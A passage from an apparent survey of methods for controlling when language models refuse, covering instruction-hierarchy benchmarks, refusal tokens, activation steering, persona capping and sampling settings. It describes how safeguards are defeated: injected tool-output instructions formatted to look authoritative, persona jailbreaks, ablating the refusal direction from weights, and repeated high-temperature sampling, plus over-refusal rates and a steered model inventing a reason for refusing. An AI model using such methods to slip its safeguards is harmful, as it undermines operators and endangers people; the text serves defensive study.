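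Models follow this ranking unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), an independent comparison, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts in which either a user challenged the system prompt or a tool's output contained an instruction that the user hadn't given. The table shows how often selected models kept to the higher-ranked requirement.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
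| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show that a model can resist challenges from users and still obey commands hidden in documents. When the system prompt stated a rule plainly, models followed it under direct challenge 78.3% of the time on average. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%.

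Most of these conflicts involved harmless behaviour, such as using a forbidden word, and each had only one user message. They test whether models prioritise the system prompt over the user's message, which is only part of resisting a jailbreak. A user who asks for something harmful may not contradict any instruction in the system prompt.

Some models barely use the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system message, those that favour the user and those for which the source of an instruction makes no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user's instructions, so steering such a model through its system prompt gives an operator little protection against contrary instructions from a user.

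In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), every model's accuracy on coding tasks fell steadily as the number of instruction ranks rose from 6 to 12, and more reasoning effort seemed unlikely to fix this. Researchers are trying several kinds of training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to consider how the system's and user's instructions relate before answering. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises violations by severity. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected answers, so it needs no human or model judge.

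### Safety rules that change with the application

A ranking determines which instruction takes priority, but the model must also be able to follow that instruction. This is difficult when the operator's instruction is a detailed safety policy that differs from the one the model learned in training. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a games company that allows blood and dead bodies in its stories but not severed limbs.

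They found that GPT-4o-mini, which they believed had been trained on ranked instructions, did not follow such rules well. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and made the score negative if the answer broke the operator's rules, so an unhelpful refusal scored 0. Adding the rules to GPT-4o-mini's prompt lowered its average score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples lowered it to 0.222.

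To solve this, they trained a model on the same requests under different rules. They sorted risks into eight categories, so a set of rules could allow any of 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and wrote ten templates for expressing each combination in words. They gave each sampled answer a penalty: small for including a permitted risk, larger for failing to address the request and largest for including a forbidden risk. They used these penalties to build 122,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer to a request for a violent scene could then be a full response under one set of rules and a refusal under another.

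With rules about risks covered in training, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were helpful and obeyed the rules rose from 24% to 52%, while the share that were helpful but broke the rules rose from 2% to 5%. With rules about weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had held out of training, helpful answers that obeyed the rules rose from 15% to 43%, and helpful answers that broke them rose from 3% to 8%. The score subtracts as much for a helpful answer that breaks the rules as it adds for one that obeys them. That may be reasonable for violent fiction, but an operator concerned about weapons would want a much heavier penalty for violations.

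Newer models can follow a supplied policy more reliably. Guo and colleagues' training reduced GPT-5-Mini's rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy, without making the model less helpful.

### Keeping a model to its job

An operator with a narrow application can avoid many difficult judgements about harm by having the model refuse everything outside the application's purpose. For example, a shopping assistant that declines all chemistry questions doesn't need to identify the dangerous ones.

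In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared five ways to restrict a model to permitted tasks. One was a system prompt that named those tasks. Two others used fine-tuning and preference training to make the model give a stock refusal to other requests. A fourth used a separate classifier that read the model's internal activations and determined whether the model could answer. The fifth, called circuit breakers, trained the model so that its activations on unwanted requests no longer resembled the original ones, which disrupts its answers.

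The table gives average results for Mistral 7B when it was meant to accept only maths and programming tasks. "Familiar" requests are of kinds the trained methods had learned to reject, and "new" requests are of other kinds.

| Method | Permitted requests rejected | Familiar unwanted requests rejected | New unwanted requests rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
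| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Classifier | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

The system prompt alone failed even without an attacker. Fine-tuning worked well on familiar requests but missed about half of the new ones. Training on a wider variety of unwanted tasks improved it. Circuit breakers held up best against adversarial prompts. Yunis and colleagues suggest this is because the method changes how the model represents the whole prompt, while fine-tuning and preference training change only how it represents the end.

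However, small changes in the length of training could greatly alter how well circuit breakers perform. They also work by breaking the answer, so an operator who wants an explained refusal would have to detect the broken answer and supply the explanation separately.

Confining a model to permitted tasks also leaves those tasks open to misuse. A user might present a harmful request as a programming problem, the same kind of disguise that got past ordinary safety training in tests by Yuan, Jiao and colleagues.

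### A token that announces a refusal

These methods all steer the model through its input, but an operator can also use its output. *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* (William_S, 2023), a January post on the forum LessWrong, proposed training models to produce a special token before every refusal. The software would remove the token before showing the reply and would never let a user put it in a prompt.

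The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the software can read the probability of a refusal before the answer begins. Using that probability to decide whether to refuse makes the outcome depend less on random sampling. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. Software that refuses whenever the probability is above 50% would refuse all 100 times.

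William_S also suggested separate tokens for different levels of harm. A system might decline to tell a tasteless joke only if the probability of the token for mild harm exceeded 50%, but decline to give bomb instructions if the probability of the token for serious harm exceeded 1%. Refusals could be switched off for trusted users, such as safety testers.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built and tested a system that lets an operator adjust when a model refuses without retraining it. They put a "refuse" token before every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token before every other answer. At run time, the operator sets a threshold T, and the software inserts the refuse token if its probability is greater than T. If the probability is 0.3, for example, the model answers at a threshold of 0.5 and refuses at 0.2.

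The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 similar requests that deserved an answer, then tested it on 1,000 requests it should decline and 379 it should answer. Only some of the refusals concerned safety. Others were responses to questions that were incomplete, had no definite answer or needed abilities the model lacked.

The refusal tokens helped even before anyone set a threshold. Refusals of requests the model should have answered fell from 18.2% to 13.3%, while correct refusals rose in every category. The model also became more consistent, with five sampled answers to the same request all agreeing on whether to refuse 87% of the time, compared with 81% without the tokens.

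Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and mistaken refusals rose to 22.8%. Separate tokens for each category gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for only the two categories with the most missed refusals reduced those misses, and mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Category tokens could also help an operator choose which explanation to give, although a category is only a rough guide to the reason for a refusal.

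An answer doesn't always match the token it begins with. A judge classed 29 of the 1,048 answers that began with the refuse token as real answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with the respond token as refusals. Many of the 29 were harmless, such as a disclaimer that the model has no personal opinions followed by a useful summary. The probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so an operator has to choose a threshold by testing and can't assume that 0.3 means a 30% chance that refusal is right.

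Jain and colleagues assumed that users weren't malicious, so their results don show how well thresholds resist jailbreaks. Even without a threshold, the model with a single refuse token declined 99.5% of unsafe requests, which left almost no room for improvement. Successfully disguising an unsafe request would lower the token's probability. If it fell from 0.99 to 0.05, a threshold of 0.02 would still produce a refusal, but if it fell to 0.001, only an extremely low threshold would help, and that would cause many more mistaken refusals. One commenter on William_S's post similarly objected that users can always phrase a request so that it doesn't trigger the trained refusal.

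Refusal tokens also put the decision to refuse at the start of the answer, so they can't catch harm that becomes apparent only later. Qi and colleagues found that safety training was already too concentrated at the start. William_S proposed that developers still train the model to refuse when the token is absent, and decoupled refusal training is one way to do this.

### Telling the operator from an impostor

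Anyone who can write the respond token at the start of an answer can switch off many refusals, as can anyone who can write the toxicity setting or supply permissive safety rules. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so it needs a reliable sign of who wrote each part.

Reserved tokens can prevent users from sending control tokens themselves if the software deletes any that they type. Jain and colleagues say that people who reach a model through an API should not have access to the respond token. Anyone who has the model's weights can bypass this protection, because it depends on the software around the model. SteerLM's labels are harder to reserve because they consist of ordinary words and numbers.

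An attacker may not need the real token if the model responds to an imitation. McCauley and colleagues tested this with instructions hidden in tool outputs. Models resisted 75.4% of plain instructions, but 69.6% of those formatted to appear outside the tool's data. Resistance fell to 64.0% when the text also acknowledged the real data and asked the model to pause its task. Detailed warnings in the system prompt roughly halved the gap in resistance between the easiest and hardest versions, from 14.8 to 7.9 percentage points.

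Training can reduce the problem further. Guo and colleagues found that their model resisted fake system messages significantly better, even though they had kept this strategy out of training. In a harder test, where people adapted their attacks to the model's replies, its robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one in eight of these attacks still worked.

Ranked roles also depend on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model trained to trust privileged roles will give more weight to whatever text the software places in them. If a faulty application copies part of a web page into the system message, the training that normally protects the model will make it more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in that text.

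Authentication restricts who may use the channel. Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, should submit safety rules, and that the model's provider should review them. End users could use only a version with the approved rules already in place. Zhang and colleagues don't test this process. McCauley and colleagues make a similar distinction for tools. A system prompt can tell a model to obey an authenticated permission checker, but a document that claims to contain an authorisation has no authority.

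Authentication can't make the model follow the approved rules, and a user may still persuade it to ignore them. If an operator's rules only add restrictions, a user who defeats them still faces the refusals learned in training. Rules that permit otherwise forbidden content are riskier, because the model has to be trained to relax its refusals when it receives them, and a convincing forgery could then unlock content that the operator never approved. A provider can limit this risk by preventing run-time rules from permitting content on the most dangerous subjects.

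## Steering by changing the model's internal activations

Control codes, system prompts and refusal tokens all reach the model as text, so an attacker who imitates that text may gain the same control. The company running a model can also change the numbers the model calculates from the text. Someone who can only send prompts cannot set those numbers directly, although every prompt influences them.

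### How a steering vector works

For each token, a language model calculates a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it in a series of layers. It converts the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per activation. Each of its activations is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference between two activations gives a direction in that space. Many researchers think models represent concepts, such as humour or harmlessness, as such directions.

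Activation steering moves these points while the model runs. To steer towards refusal, a developer records activations on prompts that the model refuses and on prompts that it answers, then subtracts one average from the other:

w = (mean activation on refused prompts) − (mean activation on answered prompts)

At a chosen layer, the software then changes each activation h:

h ← h + αw

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one pushes it towards compliance.

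Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) on refused prompts and (1, 1) on answered ones. Then w, the difference between the averages, is (4, 3). With α = 1, a harmless prompt at (2, 1) moves to (6, 4), close to the refused average, so the later layers will probably produce a refusal. With α = −1, a harmful prompt at (5, 5) moves to (1, 2), close to the answered average, so the model will probably comply. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the developer can change α for each request or stop steering.

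### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones, rather than sorting prompts by how each model had responded. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones, so both methods should give similar results. But the resulting vector may represent both the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it. Each layer and token position gave a candidate vector, and the researchers kept the one that best switched refusal on and off for a separate set of prompts.

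Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction made them answer harmful ones. Anyone with a model's weights can therefore weaken its refusals by removing that direction.

One of the induced refusals also suggests that a model that has started to refuse can make up a reason that fits the topic. When the researchers added the vector to Google's Gemma 7B and asked for three physical benefits of yoga, the model declined and explained that yoga can be dangerous without proper guidance. The added vector had caused the refusal, so this sensible-sounding explanation was wrong about the cause.

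Refusal may not always depend on one direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with one, two, three and five directions at a time. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if a single direction can switch it on and off and extra directions add almost nothing. Refusals that came from safety training passed this test. However, different ways of calculating the refusal direction produced different directions that worked about equally well, so it is a simplification to speak of only one. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training, which teaches a model to refuse through several directions, also suggests that the number of directions isn't fixed.

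Refusals that came from an instruction behaved differently, and even five directions calculated from examples of them couldn't control them reliably. The researchers produced these refusals by telling the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a comparison of nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the five directions from Llama had little effect, and removing them from Qwen often made its answers incoherent. The direction for safety refusals had little effect on these refusals either.

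The experiment gives little support for relying on a system prompt to keep a model refusing after someone has disabled its trained refusals. When the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, removing the single safety direction still suppressed the refusals. An instruction to refuse every request still worked, but it would make an assistant useless. Wang and colleagues tested only two small models, with 50 prompts in each setting.

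### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

A refusal vector that the software adds to every prompt makes the model refuse nearly everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a second vector to decide when to add it. This condition vector, c, captures how activations on harmful prompts differ from those on harmless ones. The rule is

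h ← h + f(s) · αv, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

Here v is the refusal vector, θ is a threshold, and s measures how closely the activation lines up with c, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same line). If c points along (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) has length 5 and extends 3 along c, so s = 3/5 = 0.6. The software steers this activation if θ is 0.5 but does not steer it if θ is 0.7. At some layers harmful prompts have lower values of s than harmless ones, so the software steers when s is below θ instead.

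To find c, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | After | Harmless refused, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
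| OLMo 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Conditional steering therefore brought models with weak refusals up to the level of a model with extensive safety training, without changing their weights.

The conditions can also be narrower than harm in general. Lee and colleagues built separate vectors for topics such as hate speech, legal opinions and health advice, and combined them into rules such as refusing a prompt if it matches either of two topics. They also made a model refuse everything outside one topic by reversing a comparison. This worked better for topics that differed clearly from the rest, such as hate speech, than for topics like legal opinions. The software records which condition matched, so an operator could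 give users an accurate reason for a refusal, which the steered Gemma couldn't do for yoga.

These results provide little evidence about manipulation, because the main experiments included no jailbreaks and the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions rather than ones that resemble harmful requests. The method also depends entirely on the condition to detect harmful prompts. If a disguise keeps a harmful prompt on the wrong side of the threshold, the software doesn't add the refusal vector, and the model refuses only if it would have done so without steering.

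### Turning up a refusal feature

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harm, so a vector made by subtracting their average activations may change other things too. Researchers hoped to steer more precisely with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early success in which turning up one feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

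O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already received extensive safety training. Their autoencoder had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active for any token. They had the model refuse one obviously dangerous request and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then increased the activation of these candidates on other prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently.

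The table compares two strengths of this steering with a system prompt instruction to consider safety before responding. The first row includes disguised requests. The second row covers an attack that works gradually through a conversation. Its figures are success rates by attempt, averaged across five harmful topics.

| | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
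| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Attack attempts that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge score | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Maths score | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model harder to manipulate, but with side effects few operators would accept. At the higher strength, Phi-3 Mini refused two thirds of the safe prompts and lost more than half of its maths score. The system prompt stopped slightly more of the conversational attacks with almost no loss of ability, but it was much less effective against single unsafe prompts and caused more refusals of the XSTest look-alikes.

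The lower test scores seem to come from forcing a feature to a high value on every token, whatever the feature represents. Over-refusal doesn't explain them, because the researchers found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the knowledge and maths questions. The model got more answers wrong, and on multiple-choice questions it picked option C far more often than the others. To test whether safety was to blame, the researchers turned up a feature for Western philosophy instead. The model then made false claims, such as that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and its performance could fall even further.

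The same trade-off was milder in a first test on Llama-3.1-8B, which used a lower steering strength. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusals of safe prompts from 3.1% to 11.9%, while the general knowledge score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when it's needed, for instance when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt.

### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

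Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that strengthening refusal is not enough on its own, because a plausibly disguised request still leaves the model strongly inclined to carry on with the task. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder at every layer.

First, the model starts an unsteered answer that the user never sees. From up to 32 tokens of this draft, the software identifies the features that contribute most to the harmful answer, then sets them to zero throughout the real answer. Second, it strengthens a fixed set of refusal features for the first eight tokens to help the model refuse coherently. The suppression continues after the opening, which matters because trained refusals have little influence once an answer is under way, as Qi and colleagues found.

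An optional gate works like conditional steering. It compares the prompt's features with a pattern typical of harmful prompts and applies the two changes only if the match is close enough.

Ding and colleagues tested this on 900 harmful requests, each hidden inside a believable task such as managing a film's crowdfunding campaign. Every request had a safe counterpart on the same subject. They used two thirds of the set to calibrate the method and the rest to test it. The main test model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

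| | No steering | Both changes, always on | Both changes, with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful responses | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Clear refusals | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |
| Answers to test questions that changed | 0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |

The gate removed nearly all the side effects. It opened for 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and only 3.5% of the harmless ones, which included the safe counterparts. The researchers report that constant steering increased over-refusal of those counterparts, while gated steering kept it close to its original level. On a 2-billion-parameter version of the model, gated steering reduced harmful responses from 88.7% to 25.6%, but 12.6% of the answers were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable.

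These gains are larger than an operator should expect on a finished assistant. Both Qwen models are base models, which rarely refused before steering. On the study's only chat model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, the rate of harmful responses was 82.0% without steering, and no method reduced it below 51.7%. The gate was also trained on prompts from the same collection it was tested on, so its near-perfect detection may not carry over to new kinds of disguise. The test prompts were fixed in advance, so no attacker was searching for wording that would keep the gate closed.

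The study reports that O'Brien and colleagues' approach did much worse, with 65.0% harmful responses and 19.0% unusable ones. But this isn't a direct test of the original method, because the version tested suppressed features that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature.

### Steering to reduce over-refusal

A developer whose model refuses too much might want to steer it the other way, towards answering. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, tested whether this weakens a model against jailbreaks. They compared five methods, which differ in how they find the direction:

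- Difference in means subtracts one average activation from another, as in the formula for w.
- A linear probe trains a simple classifier to tell two sets of activations apart and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.
- A supervised steering vector starts from example answers and adjusts the vector until those answers become more probable.
- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector, and adds a term that favours sparse solutions.
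- Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones. It keeps only the part of the first that is perpendicular to the second, and removes that part from the model's activations.

The researchers tried to protect justified refusals. The last method does this by design, and for the other four they included harmful prompts with refusals among the examples of good behaviour. They learned each direction from 256 examples and used 100 more to choose its strength. They looked for the biggest gap between how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and how often it answered harmful requests.

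They then tested four chat models. The jailbreak test put each of 25 existing jailbreak prompts before each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 combinations. The safety scores come from the classifier Llama Guard 2, and the best score is 1. The table shows each change as a range across the five methods.

| Model | Look-alikes answered | Change | Safety on plain harmful requests | Change | Safety with jailbreak prefixes | Change |
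| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | +0.16 to +0.32 | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 | +0.09 to +0.18 | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

All five methods made every model answer more of the look-alikes, and safety on plain harmful requests mostly held. It fell by 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B with the linear probe, and by 0.07 or 0.08 for Llama-3.2-3B with three of the methods. Scores for general knowledge, maths and fluency also mostly held. Only the supervised vector did significant damage, cutting Qwen's knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33. A developer who ran only these checks would have approved most of the steered models.

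With jailbreak prefixes, safety fell for every combination of model and method. The worst case was again Llama-3.1-8B with the linear probe, where safety fell from 0.55 to 0.25 while the model answered 10 percentage points more of the look-alikes. Protecting justified refusals of plain requests does not preserve them when the requests are disguised. Partial orthogonalisation kept plain refusals within 0.03 of their original level or improved them, but it still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety by 0.25 under jailbreaks.

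Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that disguised harmful prompts lie close to harmless ones in activation space. Suppose a model refuses any prompt more than 3.9 units along its refusal direction (the figures are invented). A plainly harmful request is at 6.4, a harmless look-alike at 4.5 and a disguised harmful request at 4.2, so the model refuses all three. Steering by 1 unit towards compliance moves them to 5.4, 3.5 and 3.2. The model still refuses the plainly harmful request and now answers the look-alike, as the developer wanted, but it also answers the disguised harmful request.

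The direct evidence for this account is limited to a plot of activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, reduced to two dimensions. In the plot, harmful requests with jailbreak prefixes lie much nearer to the harmless prompts than plain harmful requests do. The account fits the pattern in the table, where the methods that most reduced over-refusal often weakened the model most. Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem outside refusal: when they steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory, the models became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

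All of this steering pushed models towards compliance, so it doesn't by itself show that steering towards refusal fails. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusal, and attacks on it succeeded less often. But if the activations for harmless and disguised harmful prompts overlap, steering strong enough to make the model refuse the disguised ones will also make it refuse many harmless ones, and Phi-3 Mini did start refusing most safe prompts. A condition or gate can prevent this only if it can separate the two groups. The REINS gate separated them for the kinds of disguise it was calibrated on, so the overlap isn't complete, but an adaptive attacker would look for disguises that the gate still can't separate from harmless prompts.

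Goyal and Daumé note that developers could include jailbreaks when they choose a steering vector or its strength, though this might not help against new attacks. At a minimum, a developer who steers a model to refuse less should repeat the jailbreak tests afterwards.

### Keeping the model in its assistant role

Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would never refuse. A defence against these can act on the model's persona rather than on refusal. Earlier work had identified persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy that developers can use to monitor or steer those traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from the other characters it can play.

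Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and produced 1,200 responses per role. The axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average when it is fully in character as someone else. Roles such as reviewer and analyst are at one end, and roles such as bard, hermit and leviathan are at the other.

Without steering, persona jailbreaks produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant end substantially reduced harmful responses, usually because the model answered a safer question rather than refusing. For example, Llama was told to play an extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Without steering, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. With steering, it suggested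 boycotts and reporting violations to regulators. This resembles a safe-completion, except that the model need not tell the user what it left out.

Constant steering also moves activations that were fine to begin with, so the researchers developed a gentler method called activation capping. It sets a minimum, τ, for how far each activation must lie towards the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

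Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. With τ = 5, an activation at position 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the software adds 2v and moves it up to 5. An activation at position 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and doesn't change.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 responses, close to the assistant's own average. They applied the cap to eight adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. This is a far better trade-off than Phi-3 Mini's. But given their initial success rate, roughly a quarter or more of the jailbreaks must still have worked.

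The figure may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared many settings on these tests and reported the best. The jailbreaks were fixed and all relied on a persona, so an attack that uses a cipher or poses as a programming task might not move the model along this axis at all. The four ability tests don't measure over-refusal or cover harmless role play, which a limit on leaving the assistant's character could easily spoil.

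Capping may be useful when nobody is attacking the model. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented the most harmful of these replies. But a model's position on the axis only roughly indicates how harmful its answers will be. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers.

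A cap that suits English can be wrong for other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) recalculated the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two separate calculations in English had a similarity of 0.969, while similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal assistant state fell below the English cap, so applying that cap would alter the model's ordinary behaviour, most of all in languages with little text online.

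The steering direction transferred across languages better than the threshold did. Yoo and colleagues translated a persona jailbreak and 315 harmful requests into nine languages. Strong steering towards the assistant persona cut the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9% on average. Using a language's own direction instead of the English one improved results by at most a couple of percentage points. A developer could probably use one direction for many languages, but would need to set the threshold separately for each.

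No developer appears to have publicly confirmed using activation steering or capping to enforce refusals in a deployed assistant. Anthropic presents the Assistant Axis as research on open-weights models, with a public demonstration. A company could use such a method without announcing it, and users would struggle to tell a steered refusal from a trained one. So far, the evidence on steering as a defence comes almost entirely from open models facing attacks written before the defence existed.

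## Changing how answers are sampled

Even after steering, a model that almost always refuses a request still assigns some probability to complying answers. The sampling method determines how often those answers reach the user.

### Temperature and repeated draws

Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software converts these scores into probabilities:

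P(v) = e^(z_v / T) / Σ e^(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between scores, so unlikely tokens become more likely. As T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Suppose an answer can start with one of only two tokens. One starts a refusal and has a logit of 6, and the other starts a compliant answer and has a logit of 2. At temperature 1, the model is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to refuse as to comply. At temperature 2, it is only e², or about 7, times as likely.

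| Setting | Chance of complying in one draw | Chance of complying at least once in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Temperature 1 | 1.8% | 17% |
| Temperature 2 | 11.9% | 72% |

The last column follows from a general rule. If each draw complies with probability p, the chance of at least one compliance in N draws is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An attacker would need about 2,000 draws for a 50% chance of success at temperature 0.5, about 38 at temperature 1, and 5 or 6 at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature therefore increases the number of attempts an attacker needs but doesn't rule out success.

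The rule assumes that the draws are independent and that p stays the same. This is reasonable when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly with the same settings, but not when they revise the prompt after each refusal. The rule also applies to one request at a time, so using an average p for many different requests can overstate the risk.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how temperature affects refusals in seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It sampled ten answers to each of 2,650 prompts at each temperature. About half of the prompts deserved a refusal. At temperature 2.0, 91.9% of answers to prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws. Some of these answers were harmless, because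 the models had also refused some harmless prompts.

The average failure rate for Qwen2.5-7B is misleading because the failures were concentrated on certain prompts. At temperature 2.0, 6.2% of its answers to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had carried that risk, 47% of them would have produced at least one non-refusal in ten draws, but only 25% of the refused prompts did. An attacker therefore gains more from finding a weakly refused request than from repeating a strongly refused one.

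Ordinary temperatures also affect refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared repeated answers from four models, 70,080 responses in all. On average, a model refused in some runs but not others on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where they should in principle be identical, because serving software isn't always repeatable. The study recommends testing each prompt at least three times, because a single answer can misrepresent how a model usually behaves.

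Developers raise the temperature to get more varied stories, or several different attempts at a problem. A high temperature can also produce nonsense, so software often excludes improbable tokens. For example, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Howard and colleagues still found that 99.97% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were degenerate at temperature 2.0 with its default top-p setting of 90%, so they used a different cut-off method for that model.

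A top-p cut-off can also protect a refusal at one temperature and fail at another. In the two-token example, refusing has a probability of 98.2% at temperature 1. With top-p set to 95%, the model can sample only the refusing token, so it can't comply. At temperature 2, the probability of refusing falls to 88.1%, so the complying token stays in the set. A provider therefore has to test combinations of settings or prevent users from changing them, as Anthropic has done with some newer models.

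### Guiding one model with another

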